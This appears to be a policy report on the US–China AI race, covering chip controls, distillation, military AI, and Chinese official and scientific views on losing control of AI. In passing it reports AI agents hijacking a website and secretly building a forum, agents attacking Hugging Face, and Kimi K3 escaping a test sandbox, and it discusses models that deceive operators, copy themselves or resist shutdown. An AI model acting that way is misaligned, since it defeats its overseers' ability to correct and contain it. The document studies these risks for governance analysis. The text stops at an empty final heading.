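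Open models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. The lag is longer in some important skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for hacking and cyber defence, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. All these comparisons leave out models that American companies use internally before release, so they probably understate the American lead in AI research.

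If Chinese developers didn't also wait, the 90-day wait Amodei suggested could erase almost all of the American lead by Raschka's measure, but only about half of the American lead in cyber skills.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation is one explanation for China's small lag. A Chinese company can ask an American model large numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own. Chan says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns of this kind, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them.

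In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) adds that American officials think some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections.

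Chan also thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress. He points to technical papers in which Chinese laboratories describe real innovations, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation a model needs to process long texts. American researchers recognise this work, which makes it hard to dismiss as copying. But none of these sources separates the effect of distillation from the effects of smuggled chips, rented chips and better engineering.

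The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American companies clamped down on distillation in November, the same month the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether the clampdown or the chip rule was responsible.

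If Chinese companies depend on distilling American models, an American slowdown would be less risky. They would have less to learn when those models improved more slowly, so they could not simply keep up their old pace. They could still catch up with what American companies had already released, but overtaking them would require more research and computing power of their own.

### What Beijing did when it could buy Nvidia chips

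China lacks the best American chips because of export controls, but since 2025 Beijing has also discouraged or restricted purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell. Beijing published few of these instructions, so most of what is known about their terms comes from press reports.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China | |
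| July–August 2025 | Agrees to allow H20 sales again | The Cyberspace Administration summons Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws; officials then discourage purchases |
| September 2025 | | Regulators reportedly tell large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China |
| October–November 2025 | | Customs officers reportedly step up checks on Nvidia chips; officials reportedly tell state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones |
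| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the American government | |
| January 2026 | Issues rules for H200 sales | Customs officers reportedly block the H200; the government then reportedly approves some purchases by large companies, with conditions |

Brookings also reports that Beijing limited imports to favour domestic chipmakers after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200. These limits seem to have rationed the H200 without banning it. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, which ended in July 2025. That figure is less informative than it looks, because Washington had blocked sales for most of the quarter.

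China may have given up a great deal of computing power by turning down the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of the chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures three million of them would provide more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Nvidia might not have supplied that many, but even one million would have exceeded Huawei's 2026 output.

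Chinese developers would probably have bought far more Western chips if the government had let them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. The government's limits on buying Western chips are therefore better evidence of its priorities than the companies' spending is.

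A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and wanted above all to get it first, would have had strong reason to take every H200 it could get. Beijing's decision to refuse them is good evidence that it was not racing in this way in early 2026. The evidence is weaker if officials thought companies could get enough Nvidia chips by renting them abroad, or really feared that Washington had built spying tools into the hardware. They may also have hoped that refusing the H200 would persuade Washington to offer something better.

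### Is self-reliance a way to win a longer race?

Beijing might have limited imports of Nvidia chips because it expects to compete with the US for decades and wants to win. Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025 and could stop H200 sales just as easily. If Chinese developers built everything around Nvidia's software, another ban would cut off their supply of compatible chips. Using Huawei's chips now helps Huawei find faults and improve its software.

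Chan describes China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips as "Manhattan Project-like". The new five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in semiconductors, but sets no deadline or budget for AGI. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia supplied at least 90% before 2023. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) connects this drive to Xi's wish to insulate China from American pressure. Self-reliance would protect factories, hospitals and the armed forces even if nobody ever built AGI, so we can't treat the whole chip programme as an attempt to build it.

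Huawei does not seem to need protection to sell its current chips. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for China. Nvidia imports would therefore have taken few sales from Huawei in the short run. Limiting imports makes more sense if officials were thinking about which chips Chinese developers would use in five or ten years.

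This decision supports the view that Beijing does not expect the contest to end soon, but we can't infer from it how much Beijing wants to win, because a government with no interest in AGI could have made the same decision as one that expects to build it in 2040.

By the same standard, Washington did not put the AI race above all other goals either. An American government determined to keep its lead probably would not have allowed H200 sales to its main rival in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that such sales could help Chinese laboratories close the gap. Washington has since become stricter about remote access, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, still describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them robustly. Both governments have given up some speed in AI for other goals, the United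 States for export revenue and China for independence.

### Why Beijing lets companies give their models away

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish the weights of their leading models. Beijing could probably stop these releases, so it is also choosing to allow them.

According to Chan, companies release free models to attract developers, to whom they can then sell cloud services and technical support. Low prices also help. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an executive at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones for routine work. Open weights also let Chinese companies benefit from hardware they cannot buy. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American-built infrastructure helps these models spread.

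Remler also sees an advantage for the state. If foreign companies and governments build services on Chinese models, they may come to depend on China for updates and support, which would give Beijing leverage over them. But anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it without China's permission, so this leverage is weaker than control over a service that China could switch off.

A government that thought its best model would bring a decisive strategic advantage would not let a company publish it. But publishing models has so far done little to hurt China in its competition with America, because American companies already had better ones. Zhou notes that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on one test of finding software flaws, which suggests that Zhipu gave away something useful. But the model was well behind them in cyber skills overall. Beijing would face a harder choice if a Chinese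 model were clearly ahead of every American one.

Open release may even help China compete. Chinese laboratories have few chips each, and they need less computing power when they learn from one another's work instead of repeating it. For example, Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's method for handling long texts. America allows open release too. Amazon published the weights of a strong model, Ergo, on 1 December, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

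### Low spending and the shortage of chips

China might spend less on AI because its leaders don't want AGI very much, or because they can't buy what they would need to build it. We can't tell which from spending totals alone. Another $100 billion would not quickly get Huawei better lithography machines or enough memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China produces, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

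The chip shortage may also have influenced what Chinese officials say they want. A government that cannot compete in enormous training runs has good reason to emphasise robots and factories, and its priorities might change if it could buy more chips. Similarly, if power shortages delayed American data centres, that would not show that American companies had lost interest in AI.

How a country uses its scarce chips shows more about its priorities than how many it has. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had received only 11% of that number by August. All 907,000 together would have, on paper, about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A state that put AGI above everything else might have gathered as many as it could for a single project, despite the difficulty of connecting them and the loss to their other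 users. No public evidence suggests that Beijing has done this, but it could take over existing chips much faster than it could build factories to make more.

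## How do military rivalry and the Party's hold on power change the incentives?

A Chinese government with little interest in AGI might still pool its chips in a single project if it believed that its armed forces, or its own survival, depended on having the most advanced AI. For military reasons, American leaders could also refuse to slow down, even if voters and companies wanted them to.

### What the armed forces want from AI

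In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that war was becoming "informationised" and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". An informationised force connects its sensors, commanders and weapons through data networks. An "intelligentised" one also uses AI to interpret the data, recommend actions and guide groups of drones. By September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was writing that AI was already moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and he gave the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as his example.

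Remler explains that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to speed up military decisions, which could affect the outcome of a war over Taiwan. Chinese companies have no legal basis for refusing to help, though he notes that practical difficulties slow the PLA's adoption of civilian technology.

The PLA has an unusual reason to hand decisions to machines, since AI might make up for some of its officers' inexperience. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own press has complained about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. But the PLA serves the Party, which has long distrusted commanders who act on their own. Party leaders would probably prefer software that carries out central orders precisely to software that chooses targets on the spot.

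China's diplomatic position calls for caution with military AI but leaves room for autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including the absence of human control throughout a mission and having no way to switch the weapon off. A drone that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall order would lack at least one of these features. In a 2021 position paper, China urged major powers to develop military AI prudently, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat repeated the appeal at the United Nations in September. Neither appeal commits China to giving up any particular weapon.

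American officials have been blunter. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". Its main projects include Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with AI; Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes; and GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment. Officials in either country rarely accept so openly in writing that a system might not behave as intended.

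However, a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it does not require a person to approve each strike. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials said they planned neither but insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, they declared it a supply-chain risk. We can infer that they would not let a supplier set limits for them, but not that they wanted weapons without human supervision.

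Each side also treats the other's research as a threat. In *中国AI威胁论*, a commentary on claims that Chinese AI is a threat, 谢 (Xie Hui, 2026) of a Chinese state think tank objects to a Reuters report on China's military interest in humanoid robots. Xie points out that Reuters found no armed humanoids in active Chinese units and that the US Army is exploring similar machines. The complaint about double standards is fair, but Xie applies a similar double standard by citing Trump's plan for an "AI force" as an example of American militarisation, since Trump later described the force's job as coordinating federal work on AI.

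Most of these military uses don't require AGI. A drone that recognises tanks needs a small, reliable model that works when the enemy jams its radio link, and a larger general-purpose model might be too slow or need hardware too heavy for the drone to carry. Military rivalry therefore gives both governments a strong reason to spread AI through their armed forces quickly, but a weaker one to race towards superintelligence. Hacking is the main exception, because general-purpose models have become good at it as they have got better at programming. A government that wants the best cyber weapons therefore has reason to want the best general models too.

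### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen published his essay in the Cyberspace Administration's journal on 13 September 2026. He runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so his signed article carries more weight than a newspaper editorial, but it is not a decision by the Party centre. He opens by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers, in a passage reproduced by the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The six risks come from the Chinese text in 金融界.

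| Risk, in Chen's order | His examples | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Deepfakes, mass-produced rumours and automated commenters | "Hostile forces" |
| 2. Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws and link them into an attack | Foreign states and organisations |
| 3. Loss of secrets | AI-assisted spying; Chinese users typing sensitive data into foreign chatbots; insecure open-source agents | Foreign spies and careless users |
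| 4. Technological monopoly | Export controls, blacklists and closed models | Foreign governments |
| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions | The technology and outdated laws |
| 6. Warfare | AI that helps choose and strike targets | Rival armed forces |

In five of the six, the danger comes mainly from people who use AI against China, keep it from China or handle it carelessly. Social governance is the only one where Chen dwells on what an AI system might do without an enemy behind it, and his examples are bias and confusion about who is responsible. His list does not include an AI that escapes human control, and the columnist Catherine Thorbecke observes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that he does not mention human extinction either.

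Political security means the safety of the Party's rule and of the ideology that justifies it. To explain why it matters, Chen starts with scale. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, so anyone who could cheaply make false but convincing political material had a very large audience. Forgers once had to write each rumour themselves, but they can now use a model to generate thousands of versions, along with fake users who argue about them.

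Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French translation and commentary, takes the essay as a sign that the Party worries above all about its control of politics. The order of the list is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Under Xi's doctrine of "holistic" national security, political security is the foundation of every other kind, so a minister writing about AI, food or energy would be expected to put it first. Chen has a further reason to do so, because protecting the Party is his job.

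For his second risk, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking has entered an age of "AI versus AI". He was worried about what the models made possible, and Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either one against China. A model that finds flaws in widely used software helps its owners repair their own systems, while a Chinese power company that cannot use it stays exposed to anyone who can.

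This worry changes the incentives in the game described earlier, because being behind would hurt a country even before anyone builds superintelligence. It also gives China something to gain from an American slowdown. If American companies waited longer before building stronger models, Chinese engineers would have more time to find and repair the same flaws. Chen did not make this argument, but we should not read much into that, since his essay appeared only a day after Amodei's and he had probably finished it by then.

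### Stronger control instead of a slower pace

Chen's remedy is stronger Party leadership and more Chinese technology. According to Cowhig's translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he wants China to mobilise resources across the country, rely on itself and treat innovation as "the primary driving force", with security as "the baseline requirement". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wants officials to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing AI risks. He does not propose that anyone build AI more slowly.

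Chinese technology would help with several of his risks. If officials used only Chinese chatbots, they would send fewer secrets abroad, and if China made its own chips, export controls would do less harm. But a Chinese model that its developers could not control would be just as dangerous as an American one. Addressing that danger depends on the prevention system, especially on whether it checks what models can do as well as who made them and what they say.

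In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese debate control against speed. An American might ask how long a company should test a model if testing lets China catch up. A Chinese official might ask how many people can use a new kind of AI agent before the state is able to supervise it.

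Official Chinese statements fit this fairly well. In July Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua, the state news agency, explained that making AI safe and controllable was not meant to shackle its development. On 1 December, *People's Daily* likewise called safety and controllability an important precondition for AI's high-quality development. These texts play down any conflict between control and speed. It is easier to see in what officials do, as with the delay to Baidu's chatbot.

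Lee's contrast also helps explain why so little of China's debate about AI takes place in public. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". If that is right, we cannot infer from the lack of protest that Chinese people are content with the pace of AI, or that nobody in the bureaucracy wants to slow it.

The contrast is too simple in two ways. First, Americans also argue about control. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who could set limits on a model, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI, which is a dispute about the content of models' output. Second, the Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is ambiguous. An official who asks for controllable AI may want a system that its operators can correct and shut down, or one that will not help citizens criticise the Party. The same measure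 can sometimes achieve both, since a regulator who can take a chatbot offline for its politics can also take a dangerous one offline. But a developer could fully meet the political demand without making any progress on the technical one.

### Would a regime that prizes control fear AI more?

One view is that the Party has more reason than a democratic government to fear an AI it cannot command. According to Remler, its Leninist system tolerates no independent centres of power. An AI that acquired its own computers and pursued its own aims would be one, and the Party might lose power where a democracy would survive. Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI fit this view, and the Ministry of State Security has noticed the problem too. Four days after Chen's essay, 中新网's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) reported the ministry's account of AI agents that hijacked a website and secretly built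 an "underground forum". This was probably the July incident involving OpenAI's agents, in which case the ministry was also publicising an American failure and may have had mixed motives.

The opposite view is that such a regime is more likely to miss the danger, partly because it may mistake an obedient chatbot for a safe one. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that violations of "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks listed in the standard that Chinese models must pass before release. A model that has learned to avoid forbidden subjects can still deceive its operators while working as a programmer, and a test of its political answers measures neither its honesty nor its hacking skills. However, Chinese regulators have written about loss of control as a separate risk since 2024, so at least some officials know the difference. *Emergency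 response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues more hopefully that a state able to enforce these censorship rules could also enforce rules against catastrophic risks. This is a good argument that the state could act, but whether it would depends on what its leaders fear.

Leaders may also hear bad news late. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new disease, and the city's officials played down the outbreak for weeks. An engineer who saw a Chinese model behave dangerously might have similar reasons to keep quiet, especially if the local government had invested in the company. *Local detours on a narrow path* acknowledges that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to uphold the law consistently, but gives civil nuclear power as a counterexample. Nuclear regulators work within Party-led ministries, yet by most accounts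 they have done well, with help from international inspections. Technical competence and outside checks can therefore make up for some of the missing independence, but China's AI companies face no comparable international inspections.

The Party's leaders may also be confident that they can shut an AI system down, because they have authority over the country's data centres, power grid and companies. Remler sees the Party's eagerness to spread AI as a sign that its apparatus of control is robust, and its leaders may well agree. But a shutdown order works only if officials give it in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Beijing also could not switch off copies of Chinese open-weight models on foreign computers.

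A government that greatly fears losing control can still race if it is poorly informed about the risk. Suppose the Party dreads losing control so much that catastrophe (X) is worth −400 to it, instead of the −200 in the earlier game. With the other payoffs unchanged, it should race against a restrained rival only if the risk is below 6%. If the true risk is 15% but cautious subordinates report 5%, the Party expects 75 from racing and 70 from restraint, so it races. A government with X at −200 that knows the true risk expects 55 from racing and holds back, even though it fears catastrophe half as much.

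The evidence for poor information is stronger than the evidence for unusual fear. Chen's list suggests that his security service looks for an enemy behind each danger. If a Chinese model sabotaged a power station, his ministry might spend the first days searching for a foreign hacker. That suspicion would be reasonable, but it would delay the discovery that the model had acted without orders.

### The same test for the West

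American leaders hear bad news about AI sooner than Chinese leaders do. Companies and outside researchers publish some of the failures they find in AI models, employees sign open letters, and journalists can report what companies leave out. The July attack on Hugging Face became a national political issue within two months. Chinese engineers would have much less freedom to publish a letter like *Pacing the Frontier*.

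But American leaders can hear a warning and still dismiss it, as Trump did in September. Commercial pressure also affects which warnings reach them. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres loses money if it delays a model, so its managers have reason to describe a worrying test result as an isolated fault. They can also mistake a model's obedience in tests for safety. American developers check whether a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but a model that passes can still disobey its operators, as can a Chinese model that has learned not to discuss Taiwan.

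Elections shorten the horizon further. Slowing AI development would hurt share prices and growth before the next vote, while voters would never see the catastrophe it prevented. Xi faces no such vote and can plan for the 2040s, but he is 73 and has no public successor, so he may care more about his own position than the state's distant future. Elections can also make politicians more cautious if enough voters are frightened, whereas Chinese citizens have no comparable way to replace their leaders.

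Authority over AI is more divided in America than in China. States, courts, Congress and federal agencies can each warn of danger or oppose a reckless decision, but they can also block one another's safety rules. The Commerce Department bypassed these divisions in June when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models, but a court or a later president could limit that use.

Once convinced that an AI was dangerous, China's leaders would have fewer opponents to overcome than the leaders of a democracy. In January 2020, after weeks of delay, they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, almost overnight. They might respond to a dangerous AI in the same way, later than a democracy but more forcefully. A forceful response would do little good if the first clear sign of danger were an AI that had already spread beyond their reach.

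## What do Chinese leaders, scientists and the public say about losing control of AI?

Chinese leaders have spoken more directly about losing control of AI since 2023, but the best-known warnings from the most senior leaders do not go as far as human extinction. The people who talk about extinction are mostly scientists, though a writer in the Party's theory journal also did so in November 2026.

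### From a "gray rhino" to "loss of control"

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this remark and many later ones. MIRI is an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging quotations.

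Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, said at Davos on 21 January 2025 that if "reckless competition among countries" over AI continued, "we will see a 'gray rhino'", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted countries to agree on robust rules through the United Nations. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, which let a driver accelerate with confidence.

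Ding blamed competition between countries, and his rhino metaphor doesn't specify the danger. It could mean an AI that escaped human control, a war or a wave of cyberattacks. He was also speaking to foreign politicians and executives the day after Trump returned to office, when China had good reason to present itself as the responsible power.

Xi was more specific when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

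Xi had asked for human control in nearly the same words in 2023, but Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known use of "loss of control" about AI specifically. In January he had used the phrase about future technologies in general, at a Politburo study session. Arcesati also notes that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. A model that deceives its operators would be an inherent risk, while a criminal using a model to clone someone's voice would be a secondary one. The distinction may mean that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves. But Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment, because "control" is so ambiguous in Chinese policy.

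Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, suggests that safety moved up the agenda because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so officials can no longer treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as somebody else's problem. She adds that China wants credibility with foreign audiences who worry about AI. Fear of China's own models would matter more to a slowdown than the desire for credibility, because it would give the government a reason to restrain those models even when no foreigners are watching.

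Loss of control was a small part of Xi's speech. He spent much more of it on open-source technology, economic growth and help for developing countries. In a commentary written the same day to explain the speech, the state news agency Xinhua repeated that AI must be safe and controllable, but left out both "loss of control" and "always under human control". If the leadership had wanted to make "loss of control" one of its standard phrases, Xinhua would probably have repeated it.

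### The *Qiushi* essay

Four months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning. The *Qiushi* essay, signed Qing Yuan, is mainly about how countries should govern AI together, and the warning about human survival takes up one sentence. Qing Yuan describes four challenges:

1. AI keeps changing, and advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, so traditional tests cannot predict what they will be able to do.
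2. Security risks cross borders and make one another worse.
3. A few rich countries hold most of the large models and investment.
4. Societies disagree about ethics and about how people should live with machines.

The sentence on survival comes near the end of the second challenge, after Qing Yuan discusses faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by misjudging a situation. Qing Yuan then says that, "even more alarming", frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and a major threat to human survival might even arise.

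Qing Yuan therefore treats this danger as worse than deepfakes, cyberattacks and war, but gives no probability, timescale or signs of escape. The sentence does contain the main steps of the argument that worries Western researchers, from rapid self-improvement to misaligned goals and then extinction. Chen Yixin's list of six risks included none of these steps.

According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing Yuan might mean only a period of fast progress. The earlier remark about agents that keep evolving by themselves supports the stronger reading, but the warning about survival is the same on both.

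Many of Qing Yuan's remedies come from Xi's July speech, including early warning, emergency response and permanent human control. The essay's own suggestions include developing and sharing tools that detect risks and trace software flaws, and setting safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan wants them to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

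As written, nothing in this programme would slow AI down. Qing Yuan wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and hopes that innovation and risk control will advance together. The red lines could in principle limit the training of dangerous models, but Qing Yuan doesn't define them. The proposals for cooperation also do little to address the gravest danger, because two countries could share flood warnings for years without learning whether their models would resist being shut down.

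According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. Other readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and both judgements can be right. We know of no speech in which Xi has repeated the warning about survival, but the editors of the Party's main theory journal would probably not print a claim the leadership found unacceptable. Officials can now raise the subject without seeming to adopt a foreign preoccupation.

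The idea appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's website, a less authoritative outlet, before it appeared in *Qiushi*. The Straits Times reports that an expert explaining a 2025 safety framework on the site referred to loss-of-control risks that threatened human survival. The phrase "always under human control" had similarly moved from an expert committee to Xi. The new warning might do the same, though many expert ideas never get that far.

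The essay also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. This is only weak evidence that its editors had foreign readers in mind, because *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month and its main readers are Party officials.

### What the scientists fear

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, warned in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and he called for attention to existential risks. Such deception would undermine the tests that Chinese models must pass before release.

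Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences talks most openly about extinction. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term, and that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In a 2024 interview he said a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and later signed a statement on extinction risk by the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

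Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, chairs the expert committee that wrote the 2021 norms on human control. On the same panel as Zeng, he complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI counts him among the scientists who worry about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but quotes him only on governance. Better evidence of his concern is a 2024 article in *Science* that he and Yao wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists. It lists human extinction among the possible results of uncontrolled AI.

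Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has thought about such dangers for more than a decade. Logogram describes a 2015 article in which he predicted a "superbrain" that might be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted he did not know whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he wrote a paper on the risks of AGI with six colleagues, including Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018. They feared models that people could not interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people could not control. Logogram considers the paper early and important but often confused. For example, it presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then calls the same approach extremely difficult.

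Huang has since distinguished sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, which frightened people at once, from gradual ones, like pollution from chemical fertilisers, which built up before most people noticed. He signed the 2023 pause letter but later argued that people should build stronger defences instead of holding back AI. His academy has done little of the research those defences would need.

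Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, fears that safety research will fall behind. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, tracing a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The principle is hard to apply because researchers have no common scale for safety and capability. But Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is better evidence of his concern than the proposal.

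Zhang Bo, a veteran Tsinghua researcher, thinks people have already lost some control over AI. In 2022 he said he had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence, but it had happened while they were still rudimentary. He believes a truly intelligent machine needs some freedom, which would make perfect obedience impossible. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

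None of these scientists currently seems to be campaigning for China to slow down on its own. The closest proposal comes from Zhou Hui, a lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, he wants the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk. He would set strict conditions on using this "safety valve", and he concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

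### Why others give it a lower priority

Outside observers notice these people because they speak about the danger, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese expert opinion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is less alarmed. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT gave chatbot data leaks a higher priority, although it thought they would do less harm.

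That order is hard to justify by expected harm alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak happens every year and does one unit of harm, while losing control has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would do a billion units. The expected harm from losing control is then a thousand times that of the leak. CAICT must think the chance is far smaller than this, care less about unlikely disasters, or believe that little useful work can be done yet. It does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

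CAICT published its ranking eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its analysts may have changed their minds since. The ranking still shows that an influential Chinese institution can take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously and put other work first.

China's World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, showed a similar gap between experts and officials that month. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report there that warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures for stopping dangerous experiments. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety.

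Many people in China are sceptical that humans could lose control of AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) carries a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo, who imagines Beijing's response to a rogue AI as "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". Kuo contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with Western visions of apocalypse. Culture may influence how people imagine AI, but it can't explain much by itself, since Yao and Zeng are Chinese and have much the same fears as their Western colleagues.

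Chinese readers have also seen the case against relying on a shutdown. On 17 September the magazine *Nanfengchuang* published a long article whose headline began "Pulling the plug won't help". It covered the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. A week earlier, the state news site Guangming Online had carried a *Global Times* report, translated by Cowhig, on the Anthropic researchers' "doomsday warning".

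Chinese censors therefore do not forbid discussion of human extinction by AI, but these articles were about American warnings and American companies. A Chinese editor might find it much riskier to publish an equally frightening account of a Chinese model.

### What students and the public think

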